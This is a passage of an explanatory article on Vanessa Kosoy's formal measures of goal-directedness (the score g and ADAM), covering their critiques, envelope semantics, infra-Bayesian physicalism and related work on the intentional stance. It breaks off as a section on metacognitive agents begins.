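To assign a complexity to the function, one first represents it as an *automaton*, a device with a finite set $S$ of internal states. At each step the automaton reads a symbol, produces an output and moves to a new state. A *boolean circuit* $R$, a network of simple logic gates, carries out each of these steps. Finally, a program $P$, running on a fixed universal machine, prints the design of the circuit. The program runs once, and the circuit then runs at every step of the agent's life. Kosoy counts five quantities:

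| Quantity | How to measure it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Description complexity | Length of $P$ | Information supplied by the designer |
| Precomputation time | Steps $P$ takes | Time to train the policy |
| Precomputation space | Memory $P$ needs | Memory to train it |
| Computation time | Number of gates in $R$ | Time to run the trained policy |
| Computation space | Depth of $R$ or $\log_2 \lvert S\rvert$, whichever is larger | Memory to run it |

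In machine-learning terms, $P$ is the training code, $R$ is the trained network, and the automaton's state is the network's memory from one step to the next.

The measure $C$ is a weighted sum of the five, with a logarithm applied to the two times:

$$C = |P| + p_1 \log_2 \mathrm{size}(R) + p_2 \max\{\mathrm{depth}(R), \log_2|S|\} + p_3 \log_2 t_P + p_4\, s_P ,$$

where $t_P$ and $s_P$ are the time and memory that $P$ uses. The weights $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the *prices* of the resources in bits of program length, whose own price is 1. Kosoy leaves them open and allows some of them to be zero.

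Because the measure counts the logarithm of running time, finding a number by search adds about as much to a policy's complexity as storing it in the program. Suppose a policy needs a 40-bit number that is the only solution to a short puzzle. A designer can write the number into the program, which adds 40 bits to its length. Or the program can try all $2^{40}$ candidates, which adds about $\log_2 2^{40} = 40$ for the running time if the logarithm has a weight of 1.

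The weights on the time to produce a circuit and the time to run it determine whether it is better to compute in advance or on the spot. In the door example, the program $P_1$ had 50 bits and needed a million steps, or about $2^{20}$, to find the answer for a number. Suppose the door shows only 10-bit numbers, both weights are 1, memory is not counted, and we ignore small overheads. A circuit that carries out the million steps for each number has about $2^{20}$ gates, and printing its design takes about $2^{20}$ steps, so the total is $50 + 20 + 20 = 90$. Working out all 1,024 answers beforehand and printing a table takes about $2^{30}$ steps, but the table needs only about $2^{10}$ gates, so the total is again $50 + 10 + 30 = 90$. If the weight on running time doubles, the total is 100 for the table and 110 for the other circuit.

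$C(\pi)$ is the lowest complexity of any program that produces the policy $\pi$. The chess program with the table and the one that searches produce the same policy, so they have the same $C$. The measure accounts for running time, but only that of the least complex program, which may not be the one the agent uses.

### The score g

The same measure applies to goals and environments. For a utility function, the program outputs a discount factor, an automaton that keeps track of the history, and a circuit that computes the current reward from the automaton's state. The utility is the discounted sum of these rewards.

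Beliefs take one more step. Kosoy considers all programs that print a valid environment with finitely many states, which the agent may observe only in part, and gives each environment a weight proportional to $2^{-C}$. The resulting mixture, $\zeta_0$, is a version of the Solomonoff prior that also penalises computing. She then measures the complexity of an agent's own prior $\zeta$ by the divergence

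$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) .$$

It is the smallest possible divergence between the two sets of weights when $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are written as mixtures of the same environments. It is zero if the agent's prior is $\zeta_0$, and infinite if the agent completely rules out something that $\zeta_0$ allows.

The *goal-directedness score* of a policy is then

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,\zeta}\;\Big[\,\min_{\pi'} C(\pi') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) - C(U)\Big],$$

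where the minimum covers every policy $\pi'$ that earns at least as much expected utility as $\pi$, by the standards of $U$ and $\zeta$. The observer tries every combination of goal and beliefs. For each one, the observer finds the cheapest policy that would do as well as $\pi$ and subtracts the complexity of the explanation. The best result is the score.

Suppose that under some explanation the simplest policy that does as well has complexity 400, the beliefs have complexity 60 and the goal has complexity 40. The score is at least $400 - 60 - 40 = 300$, and it is exactly 300 if no other explanation gives a higher value. The contrived reward gives a much lower value because it has to contain the policy. Its own complexity is therefore about 400, and even with beliefs of zero complexity the result is about zero. A constant reward doesn't help either, because a policy that does nothing then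 does just as well.

| Explanation of the policy | Cheapest policy that does as well | Beliefs | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple goal that is hard to achieve | 400 | 60 | 40 | 300 |
| A reward for following the policy | 400 | 0 | about 400 | about 0 |
| A reward that never changes | about 0 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The observer can still use the contrived reward, but it cannot raise the score. A list of coin flips with complexity 400 has no better explanation than the contrived reward, so it should score about zero. A policy always does as well as itself, so $g(\pi)$ can never exceed $C(\pi)$. A rock has a simple policy, so it also scores about zero.

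Taking the minimum over $\pi'$ keeps needless complexity out of the score. If an eccentric chess player's policy has a complexity of 1,000, but a simpler policy with a complexity of 400 wins as often, the extra 600 is not further evidence that the player wants to win.

Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's *optimisation power*, which measures how unlikely it is to get an outcome at least as good by chance. Here the outcomes are policies, and a policy has probability about $2^{-C}$. In the example, a random draw would do as well as $\pi$ with probability around $2^{-400}$.

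A high score requires a goal that is easy to state and check but hard to achieve. A program that contains the goal and the beliefs and searches for the best policy is always one candidate for $\pi'$. In the example, the explanation accounts for about 100 of that program's complexity. Since no policy that does as well has a complexity below 400, the search and the running of its result must account for about 300 more. With a weight of 1 on time and none on memory, the search would take on the order of $2^{300}$ steps if it accounts for nearly all of that 300. No physical agent could carry out such a search, so an agent that scores 300 must have reached its policy some other way, for instance by containing much knowledge that a blind search would take that long to find.

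This makes the program-guessing game a poor test of agency. An agent can play well by running each program and repeating its output, so its policy needs little more than an interpreter, a fairly short program that can run other programs. The rules of the game also need an interpreter to determine which answer is right.

### A gap in the charge for beliefs

Kosoy intended the definition to stop an observer from hiding the policy in either the goal or the beliefs. It prevents hiding the policy in the goal, but as written it still allows some ways of hiding it in the beliefs.

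Let $\nu$ be an environment that gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent first departs from the earlier list of coin flips, and 0 forever after. Suppose the agent's prior puts weight $1 - 2^{-10}$ on $\nu$ and weight $2^{-10}$ on $\zeta_0$. Every hypothesis in $\zeta_0$ keeps at least $2^{-10}$ of its original weight, so the divergence is at most 10, however complicated $\nu$ is. The goal is to earn reward, which might add another 10. A policy that does as well has to follow the list for about 99.9% of the discounted future, so its complexity is nearly 400. Subtracting the 20 gives the meaningless list a score of about 380.

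The divergence in this direction penalises a prior for neglecting hypotheses, so it excludes completely dogmatic agents, but it barely penalises a prior for adding a hypothesis. The reverse divergence would penalise the addition by nearly the full complexity of the added environment. Kosoy's 2023 version of the score addresses the problem by penalising the description of the prior itself instead.

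### The wrapper objection

One reader of Kosoy's definition thought that it could not work even for goals. Any deterministic policy can be turned into a reward function by adding a *wrapper*, a few lines of code that compare the agent's actions with the policy's and pay out if they match. Every policy therefore optimises some reward with hardly any overhead. The conversion also works backwards, since the policy can be recovered from the reward by removing the wrapper. So if anyone finds a shorter way to write the reward, the policy becomes shorter by the same amount, and

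$$C(\pi) \le C(U) + e$$

for some small constant $e$. The reader concluded that the policy could never be much more complex than the reward, and no policy could get a high score.

Kosoy replied that the inequality is right for the contrived reward, and that this is why her definition discards that reward. For other rewards, $C(\pi)$ can be far greater than $C(U)$. The overhead that the reader calls small is very large in her terms, because she accepts an explanation only if it is much simpler than the behaviour, which means its overhead must be negative.

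Her reply answers the objection, which shows only that every policy has one worthless explanation. The score depends on the best explanation. In the example, the contrived reward satisfies the inequality and gives about zero, but the simple goal still gives 300.

### The score without limits on computing

Kosoy began accounting for the computing resources a policy uses because the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$ seemed to have a description of length $K(U) + K(\zeta) + c$. She later corrected this argument, which assumes that a program can find the best policy. That assumption fails for the Solomonoff prior, which is not computable even though every hypothesis in it is. The phrase "the optimal policy for this prior" is short and specifies a definite policy, but there may be no program that can produce that policy.

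Description complexity measures the length of programs, so it can be much greater for the policy than for the explanation after all. A computable policy can come closer and closer to the optimum, but it may need more and more bits to do so. This gives a second version of the score, with $K$ in place of $C$ and the ordinary Solomonoff prior as $\zeta_0$:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,\zeta}\;\Big[\,\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) - K(U)\Big].$$

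If, under some explanation of finite complexity, no computable policy earns as much as $\pi$, the minimum is infinite, and Kosoy calls $\pi$ *perfectly goal-directed*. Such a policy must be uncomputable, since a computable $\pi$ would itself be a policy that earns as much. It must also be optimal, because computable policies can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely, and if $\pi$ were suboptimal, one of them would earn more.

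The choice of universal machine matters much less for $g$ than for the Legg-Hutter measure. Changing the machine changes $g$ by at most a constant and does not affect which policies are perfectly goal-directed.

The version with prices remains useful because it can distinguish among agents that a computer could run. Kosoy expects the two versions to agree in one respect. Raising the prices can lower a policy's score by no more than a constant, and she thinks a policy that is perfectly goal-directed at low prices remains so at higher ones. With a single resource, one could rate an agent by the lowest price at which it becomes perfectly goal-directed. The prior $2^{-C}$ has the same form as the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution in physics, with prices in place of thermodynamic quantities, and Kosoy speculates that this lowest price might behave like the point at which a substance changes phase.

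### ADAM

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* the score has a new form and a name, the *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure* or ADAM:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,M}\;\Big[\,\min_{\pi'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M}^{\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M}^{\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\Big].$$

Here $U$ is any computable utility function with values between 0 and 1, $M$ is any universal Turing machine, and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior for $M$. The choice of $M$ now represents the agent's beliefs. $K(U,M)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the machine together, so anything they have in common counts only once.

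This change fixes the problem for beliefs, because a machine whose prior strongly favours the environment that rewards following the coin flips must have that environment built in. The machine's description is then about as long as the list, so the list's score falls back to about zero.

Kosoy lists four properties of ADAM as easy to check, without writing out the proofs. First, AIXI's score is infinite whenever no computable policy earns as much as AIXI does by AIXI's own standards. Second, a computable policy satisfies $g(\pi) \le K(\pi)$ up to a constant, because $\pi$ is one of the policies that do as well as $\pi$. She reads the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and scores 300, the other 700 serve no purpose that a simple goal can explain. Third, there are computable policies with arbitrarily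 high scores in which nearly every bit contributes. Fourth, changing the machine that defines $K$ changes the score only by a constant. The Legg-Hutter measure requires someone to choose the machine that defines the prior, whereas here the observer tries every machine, with a penalty for the length of each one's description.

There are other ways to formalise this idea. One could draw a policy at random, with simpler policies more likely, and calculate how improbable it is for that policy to do as well as $\pi$, instead of looking for the simplest policy that does. One could also average over explanations rather than take the best. Kosoy does not know whether these variants agree with ADAM up to a constant. She slightly prefers ADAM because she hasn't been able to show that nearly all the bits of a policy can contribute under the variants.

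Not much else is certain about ADAM. Since $g(\pi)$ is at most about $K(\pi)$, a short deterministic program can't produce a policy with a high score. Coin flips easily produce complexity, but Kosoy conjectures that they don't produce agency. If a program $\varpi$ turns a sequence $r$ of coin flips into a policy, then up to a constant

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[g(\varpi(r))\big] \le K(\varpi) .$$

If this conjecture is true, a 50-bit program that turns coin flips into policies would produce policies that score no more than about 50 on average, even if most of them took thousands of bits to describe. She would also like to know whether, for every number $n$, some policy scores at least $n$ but not much more.

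### Reading off the goal

An observer can use a score to tell that a policy pursues some goal, but Armstrong and Mindermann's challenge was to identify which one. ADAM suggests taking the utility function with the highest score, or any that come close. The contrived reward almost never qualifies, because its score is about zero.

Several quite different goals might still come close. Kosoy expects this for a rock, since there is no natural way to ascribe a utility function to it. She hopes the goal becomes nearly unique for policies with a very high score. To simplify the question, she fixes the prior and considers only policies that have an infinite score and are optimal for some computable utility function.

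Even then, some ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which policy is best. Other transformations can change it. For example, squaring the rewards in the program-guessing game lowers the reward for declining from 0.6 to 0.36 but leaves the rewards of 0 and 1 unchanged. Guessing at random, with an expected value of 0.5, would then be better than declining.

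In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* Kosoy therefore proposed the following conjecture. If the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions $U_1$ and $U_2$, then around every infinite history there are numbers $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$ such that

$$U_1 = \alpha U_2 + \beta$$

for all histories that agree with it for long enough.

The conjecture is false. A reader asked what would happen if the utility function changed slightly in a situation far from anything the optimal policy would bring about. In Go, for example, changing the value of a strange position that a good player never reaches from $-1$ to $-1.01$ can't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed and gave a counterexample in which $U_2$ equals $U_1$ everywhere except after an action that the policy never takes, where $U_2$ is 0. Taking that action still has no advantage, so the policy is optimal for both functions. But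 after that action $U_2$ is constant, while $U_1$ need not be.

Another reader constructed two utility functions that are not equivalent in Kosoy's sense, even though always choosing the same action is optimal for both under plausible assumptions about the prior. That policy has a low score because it is so simple, and the conjecture was not about low-scoring agents. The reader suspected that the problem also affects agents with an infinite score but found it hard to construct an example.

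An earlier, weaker conjecture was roughly that if a policy scores highly enough under two explanations, then a policy optimal under one must be nearly optimal under the other. The two goals could differ, as long as acting on one also served the other. Kosoy came to think that her formal statement of this conjecture was also false, although some other version of either conjecture might be true.

The weaker aim is enough for Kosoy's purpose. A critic objected that even if the conjecture were true, it would not recover an agent's utility function, since different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that she is not trying to recover the function. She wants a system that observes an agent and then pursues the agent's goal better than the agent can. If the agent is already optimal, the system can copy it. The interesting case is an agent that does as well as its limited computing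 power allows, observed by a system with more computing power.

But the counterexample is also a difficulty for this plan. A more capable system will have reasons to do things that the observed agent never does, and those are the situations in which the agent's behaviour gives the least evidence about its goal. Kosoy has so far answered only part of Armstrong and Mindermann's challenge. She can explain why the contrived reward is a bad interpretation of a policy, but has not shown that the good interpretations agree with one another.

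### Powerful optimisers with short programs

Another criticism is that ADAM may give low scores to some very capable agents. AIXI*tl*, the bounded version of AIXI, is a general method with settings that limit program length and running time. A program for such an agent consists of its goal, the general method and the settings. Suppose these take 40, 200 and 20 bits. If the observer explains the agent by the agent's own goal, the simplest program that does as well needs at most 260 bits, because the agent's own program is that long. Subtracting 40 bits for the goal gives this explanation a score of at most 220.

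Giving the agent more computing power hardly changes this. A short formula such as $2^{2^{100}}$ can describe an enormous time limit, and fast-growing functions like Ackermann's can describe far larger ones in a few more bits. So an agent could pursue a demanding goal with almost unlimited computing power and still score only slightly more than a much weaker agent of the same design. The critic considered whether some other goal might explain the agent better and found this unlikely, but did not prove it.

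Kosoy answered that she was aware of the problem and regards this form of ADAM as a toy model because of it. A realistic version would use a measure like $C$, which takes running time into account. A search through $2^{300}$ possibilities would then add 300 to a policy's complexity even if its program were very short. She would ultimately like to base the measure on a prior that favours simple hypotheses and also makes planning feasible, but nobody has found one yet.

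A related dispute concerns how high a policy with a limited number of internal states can score. An automaton with $n$ states takes at most about $n \log n$ bits to describe, so its policy can't score more than that, which is around 20 million bits for a million states. Kosoy asked whether scores anywhere near this limit are possible.

A reader argued that they are not. The argument uses a program that tries every automaton with up to $N$ states, measures how well each one does under $U$ and $M$, and copies the best. If $N$ is at least $n$, this program does as well as $\pi$. Its description contains only $U$, $M$, $N$ and a fixed set of instructions, so subtracting the explanation leaves little more than the bits needed to describe $N$. For a million states that is at most about 20 bits, and usually fewer, because $N$ can be any larger number with a short description. In general, the score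 could grow no faster than the inverse of the busy beaver function. The busy beaver function gives the largest number that a halting program of a given length can produce. It outgrows every computable function, so its inverse grows extremely slowly.

The reader saw one obstacle: a program can't always decide which of two utilities is greater. Utilities are real numbers, and a program calculates them only to finite accuracy, so if two of them are equal it may keep comparing them forever. The reader thought that Kosoy should change her definition to allow such comparisons, and that the argument would then work.

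Kosoy pointed to a more basic obstacle, which is that measuring how well an automaton does means averaging over the Solomonoff prior, and no program can do this exactly. A program could approximate the average if it contained some bits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, but those bits are incompressible and would make the description longer. The reader conceded this and asked for an example in which good performance really is hard to detect.

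Kosoy also rejected the change of definition. If a program could always compare two utilities exactly, the utility could depend on only a finite number of time steps, which excludes even ordinary discounting. The optimal policy would then have a finite description, and no agent could have an infinite score. The reader still thought the definition looked mistaken, because a program might be unable to tell whether an endless run of zeros and an endless run of ones have the same utility. Kosoy disagreed because a program can always compare the two utilities to any desired accuracy. She added that one could require the utility to be computable by a finite automaton, as the version that accounts for computing resources already does.

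Her reply shows only that policies with finitely many states could get high scores. This is possible because nobody can compute how well a policy does under the prior, but for the same reason, nobody can compute the score.

### Computing as evidence of a goal

The earlier proposals penalised computation by lowering the rating of whatever did the computing. Here the complexity of the policy raises the agent's score, and the penalty applies to the goal and beliefs used to explain its behaviour. If the goal and beliefs have a fixed complexity of 100, and the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well rises from 400 to 500, the score rises from 300 to 400. An agent gives better evidence of having a goal when it deals with a problem that no simple policy could solve.

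An agent can't raise its score by wasting time. If a chess program runs an idle loop before each move and the delay doesn't affect the game, its policy is unchanged. The score depends on the least complex program that does as well, which leaves out the loop. For the same reason, the score gives the agent no incentive to think less. Unlike the penalties that guide the choice of a policy, this penalty appears only in the observer's calculation, not in the agent's reward or prior. It rules out contrived explanations, and in ADAM it does so for beliefs as well as goals. The formula doesn't specify whether an agent's requests to an envelope are part of the behaviour that the observer explains.

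## Whether internal computation counts as behaviour

People who try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour often ask whether behaviour is enough, or whether having a goal also depends on how the system produces that behaviour. The goal-directedness score $g$ depends only on the system's policy, and Kosoy says that whether this is enough depends on what the policy covers. In Turing reinforcement learning, the policy includes the agent's requests to its envelope as well as its actions in the world. Kosoy says that such a policy reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts". The score is then far from purely behavioural, because an observer who saw only the agent's actions could not calculate it.

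Philosophers similarly dispute behaviourism, the view that mental states are just dispositions to behave in certain ways. The usual objection is that such definitions are circular. Wanting coffee disposes people to go to the kitchen only if they believe the coffee is there, and that belief leads them there only if they want coffee. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, avoid the circle by defining all the states together. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can do the same if their definitions may refer to whatever causes the dispositions. Kosoy's policy reveals less of the agent's interior than such definitions would, because it includes the core's exchanges with the envelope but not the core's internal workings.

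### Source code and envelope semantics

To identify such an agent in the physical world, an observer must specify its source code and its *envelope semantics*, the rule that determines which answers the envelope may give. The source code mainly serves to locate the agent in the universe, and Kosoy thinks this alone might make little difference to how behavioural the score is. The semantics matter more, because without them an observer cannot tell which of the agent's signals are requests or what would count as a correct reply.

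*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) defines the semantics as a relation between a *destiny* $d$ and a *computational universe* $y$. A destiny is a history that runs to the end of the period under study, and a computational universe is a complete list of what every program prints. The relation, written here as $d\,\mathcal{E}\,y$, holds if nothing in the destiny contradicts the list. Kosoy and Appel leave the details of the computer open, but typically, if $d$ contains a request to run program $p$ followed by the answer 1, the relation holds only if $p$ prints 1 in $y$.

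Suppose there are only two programs, $p$ and $q$, and each prints 0 or 1. There are then four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the output of $p$. A destiny in which the agent requests $p$ and receives 1 is consistent with 10 and 11. A destiny with no requests is consistent with all four.

Kosoy suggests that the score may also have to penalise the complexity of the semantics. One reason is that an observer could otherwise read requests and answers into anything. With a long enough codebook, an observer could interpret a candle's flickering as a record of somebody analysing chess positions. If the score counts the codebook's length, the codebook adds about as much to the length of the explanation as the chess analysis it supplies. Penalising the semantics in ADAM would mean replacing $K(U,M)$ with $K(U,M,\mathcal{E})$.

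The semantics also determine how much the envelope can compute, and Kosoy treats this computing power as a second characteristic of an agent's intelligence, beside $g$. The example of the door with the display shows why one number isn't enough. The short program $P_1$ needed a million steps, and the agent had time for a thousand. With an envelope a thousand times faster, the same core can run $P_1$ and answer in time without any change to its code. Kosoy has not settled on a way to measure this power.

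In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she uses the same idea to explain how an AI system could pursue a person's goals better than the person does. The system might have extra sensors and more ways to act, but she finds this advantage disappointing because the system should also be better at thinking. She thinks faster hardware behind the internal interface is a better model of "cognitive power".

### Which computations the universe runs

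To apply any of this to a physical system, an observer needs a way to tell which programs the system is running. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy has since renamed Formal Computational Realism, is a theory of how to do so. It grew out of Turing reinforcement learning, but it was meant to fix a flaw in agents that are modelled as separate from their environment.

In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy explains the fault informally. The laws of physics describe things such as fields and particles, but an agent outside the world needs hypotheses about its own observations. It therefore has to add a *bridge rule* that translates fields and particles into, for example, the pixels of its camera. The rule is long and messy, and it gives the agent's point of view a special place in its physics. Suppose somebody throws a towel over the camera, turning every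 pixel black. The hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel is black is absurd as physics, but it adds only a few bits to a hypothesis about pixels, so the agent has to take it seriously.

A physicalist agent uses hypotheses about the whole universe that give it no special place. It knows its source code, searches the universe for places where that code runs, and expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere under some hypothesis, the agent can largely ignore that hypothesis.

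Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the computational universe and the physical state. The *bridge transform* extracts from this belief a set $\alpha$ of the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. If $\alpha = \{10, 11\}$, the physical state determines that $p$ prints 1 but leaves the output of $q$ open. Kosoy and Appel then call $p$ *realised*, meaning that the universe runs it. Roughly, the transform finds the possible sets by replacing the actual computational universe with any other member of $\alpha$, keeping the physical state fixed, and checking that the hypothesis still allows the combination.

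A lamp makes the simplest case concrete. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the output of $p$, but believes that the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if $p$ prints 1 and with probability 0.2 if it prints 0. The more these two distributions overlap, the less the lamp reveals about $p$. Kosoy and Appel prove an upper bound on the probability that nothing in the universe runs $p$, which here is

$$1 - |0.9 - 0.2| = 0.3 .$$

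If the lamp does not depend on $p$, the bound is 1 and the lamp is no evidence that $p$ runs. The same is true if a coin flip that leaves no trace decides whether the lamp shows the output or its opposite.

The transform can establish that a computation is realised but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the lamp might reveal a detail that depends on $p$. Kosoy and Appel accept this limitation so that learning more about the physical details can only reduce the agent's uncertainty.

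The method also depends on Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses. She says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform implies that more or less every program is always running. For example, if a hypothesis already includes the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, every physical state is compatible with that answer and no other, so the universe trivially "runs" the sum.

Whether a program is running may therefore seem to depend on what someone knows. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves and offer a tentative reply, which they have not turned into a theorem. They suggest that when an agent learns a fact, its memory records that fact and is part of the physical universe, so a second agent that knows the first to be rational should agree that the first agent's physical state settles the question.

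Under physicalism, an agent that uses its envelope to simulate itself should expect to experience the simulation, because its code is running there too. Kosoy and Appel recover the ordinary theory by assuming that the programs on the envelope do not involve the agent, and that the envelope's answers agree with the agent's beliefs about computations. A physicalist agent then ranks its policies as an ordinary agent with a computer would.

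In the original theory, an agent cannot prefer that fewer computations run, because more might always be running. A selfish agent must therefore rank its own death as the worst outcome and can never object to an extra copy of itself. People do not seem to have such preferences, and for a long time Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the framework. She now reports a "seemingly satisfactory" solution.

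### When the requests are real

With the set $\alpha$, Kosoy can state a condition for a physical system to contain an agent with an envelope. The agent's source code must be running, and its history $h$ must fit everything that physics leaves open:

$$\text{for every } y \in \alpha \text{ there is a destiny } d \text{ extending } h \text{ such that } d\,\mathcal{E}\,y .$$

The condition requires that any computation the agent appears to run on its envelope physically takes place. Suppose the history contains a request for $p$ and the answer 1. If $\alpha = \{10, 11\}$, the condition holds. If $\alpha$ also contains 01, the condition fails, because the physical state is compatible with $p$ printing 0 but no continuation of the history is. The agent would then have received a 1 even though nothing in the universe had determined that 1 was the right answer.

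Kosoy regards this condition as necessary but doubts that it is strong enough, because it does not seem to require the computation to cause what the agent observes. Suppose the envelope is broken and displays 1 whatever the agent requests, while a computer in another city runs $p$ and prints 1. The physical state of the universe determines the output of $p$, and the history agrees with that output, so the condition holds even though the envelope computed nothing.

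A stronger condition might use the notion of causality that Kosoy sees in physicalism, where the result of one computation can determine which others run and on what input. The condition could require the output of $p$ to control the next input to the agent's code, in which case the other computer would no longer help.

### The program and the table

Two agents play the program-guessing game. The first runs each program on its envelope and repeats the output. The second looks up the answer in a table stored in its core. Suppose that looking up an answer also takes one step, so both agents answer correctly after one step and earn 0.9. The accounts described so far compare them as follows:

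| Basis of comparison | Can it tell the agents apart? |
|---|---|
| Policy over external actions, with its value, regret and $g$ | No |
| Agent program, in bounded optimality | The programs differ but earn the same score |
| Charge for computation, in a machine game | Yes, if running a program and storing a table carry different charges |
| Policy over actions and requests | Yes, because only the first agent makes requests |
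| Bridge transform | Not if somebody filled in the table by running the programs |

The last row may be surprising, but the bridge transform counts a program as realised when the physical state encodes its output, and a table of outputs does encode it. If somebody filled in the table by running the programs, each entry would have been different if its program had printed the other bit, so the table realises the programs as well as a processor does. If the entries instead came from coin flips that happened to be right, none of them depends on a program, and the table gives no reason to think that the programs run anywhere, even though it may contain exactly the same bits.

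An observer could also treat the table as a small envelope, so that looking up an entry counts as a request. This interpretation satisfies the consistency condition if the table came from running the programs. Both agents then make the same requests and receive the same answers. They differ in the power of their envelopes, since a processor can run a program it has never received before, while a table contains results only for the programs it lists. Whether the second agent has "conscious thoughts" in Kosoy's sense therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary of its core.

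### Goals attributed from outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the *intentional stance*, in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Formalising the intentional stance* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes this stance mathematically without referring to the system's internal states. Earlier work in the same programme mapped those states to beliefs, whereas this paper starts from a *transducer*, the probabilities of a system's outputs given its past inputs and outputs. A transducer in this sense is the same thing as a policy.

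The theorist then couples the transducer to a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a success signal that the system cannot see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. If the transducer's policy is optimal, the theorist may describe the system as a rational agent that has this goal and believes it is in this environment, though the real environment may be quite different. Several such descriptions usually fit the same system. McGregor and colleagues count this as a strength, since taking the intentional stance is a choice.

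The attributed beliefs can change even when the system receives no new evidence. Suppose a prize is in box A with probability 0.8 and in box B otherwise. The system opens one box a day and never learns whether the prize was inside. After it opens A, Bayes' rule still implies that the prize is probably in A. But the best plan is to open B next, because opening A again would add nothing. The theorist can explain this by attributing to the system a belief updated as if it had not yet succeeded, which makes B certain. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. Such beliefs summarise behaviour and need not match any probability the system calculates.

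McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if some teleo-environment makes it the only optimal policy. One direction of the proof uses the familiar construction of an environment in which the first departure from the policy makes success impossible. They conclude that it may be impossible in principle to tell agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. Kosoy avoids this conclusion by penalising complicated explanations, and ADAM also avoids it when applied to external actions alone. Neither approach uses internal computation, so a measure of agency based only on external behaviour need not be empty.

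Limited resources are harder to account for from behaviour alone. McGregor and colleagues compare a policy only with others in a restricted class, such as policies without memory, rather than penalising computation. In a simple version of their example, an absent-minded driver must take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who never exits misses both. The best policy without memory is to exit with probability ½, which succeeds a quarter of the time, whereas a driver with a memory could succeed every time. The theorist must therefore know that the first driver has no memory available before calling it rational, but its behaviour shows only that it uses none.

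Under the external account, the two agents in the guessing game are the same transducer, so any goal and beliefs that fit one also fit the other. Those beliefs must include the correct answer for every program, because no external input supplies it. The account therefore attributes to the first agent knowledge that it has only after running the program.

This result depends on what the theorist counts as an input or an output, which the framework takes as given. If requests to the computer count as outputs and its replies as inputs, the two agents become different transducers, and the teleo-environment can include the computer. The theorist can then describe the first agent as ignorant until the reply arrives. The theorist can therefore use the same mathematics either to treat internal computation as behaviour or to ignore it.

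### Where the core ends

You can see the boundary between core and envelope in the wiring of a machine built with both, but there is no such wiring diagram for animals, people, or programs that mix deciding and calculating in the same code. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks what a person's inputs and outputs are. They could be the light on the retina and the contraction of muscles, or the electrical signals at the surface of the brain or of the cortex. She also asks whether they include inner monologue.

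A woman works out 17 × 24 in her head. She says to herself "17 times 20", and 340 comes to mind. Then she says "17 times 4", gets 68, and adds the two to reach 408. Her policy contains a pause followed by an answer if the boundary is at her skin, but three requests and three replies if her inner speech is a channel to an envelope. The consistency condition allows the second reading, since her brain now encodes the results of the three calculations. But it would also allow that reading if she had memorised the products at school, as it did for the table.

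Mistakes are harder to handle. If 78 comes to mind for 17 × 4, the reply contradicts every computational universe, because the product is 68 in all of them. If the semantics treat her request as exact multiplication, the condition fails and she has no such envelope. The observer could instead interpret the request as "run whatever procedure this brain uses for small products", which did return 78. The condition then holds, but the semantics must describe that procedure, quirks included, and a penalty for their complexity would count heavily against this interpretation.

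The choice of boundary also changes the score. If a search through $2^{40}$ candidates runs in the core, it can add about 40 to $g$, as it did to the complexity of a policy earlier. If it runs in the envelope, the core only has to request it, and most of the 40 disappears from the score. In the extreme case, the core makes a single request to run the program that chooses the agent's actions, and the envelope does everything else. Reporting the envelope's power beside $g$ would account for the search, but only once someone has defined a common scale for the two.

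Kosoy hopes to derive the boundary from theory instead of choosing it in advance. Physicalism would determine which computations the universe runs, and ADAM would pick out the sequences of computations that behave like agents. Together they would form an *agent detector*, which takes a hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. She suspects that a version for agents with an internal interface would treat some of a person's inner mental life as passing through that interface. She does not know how the detector would work for people in practice, and two different ways of dividing the same brain might well receive similar scores.

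## Metacognitive agents and what they can be guaranteed to learn

An agent with a core and an envelope still needs a standard of good performance. In her 2019 argument about the door, Kosoy assumed that the agent could try again after a mistake. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she allowed for traps and therefore changed the name from Turing reinforcement learning to *metacognitive agents*.

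The change of name reflects a change in what the agent should learn. An agent can't use what it learns from an action that kills it, such as stepping off a cliff, but running a program is rarely so dangerous. Kosoy therefore assumes, as an approximation, that most programs do no irreversible harm when they run. Under this assumption, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations and use them to choose its actions, even in a world it can never fully explore.

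### Credal sets, laws and metalaws

The agent's actions and observations now come in pairs:

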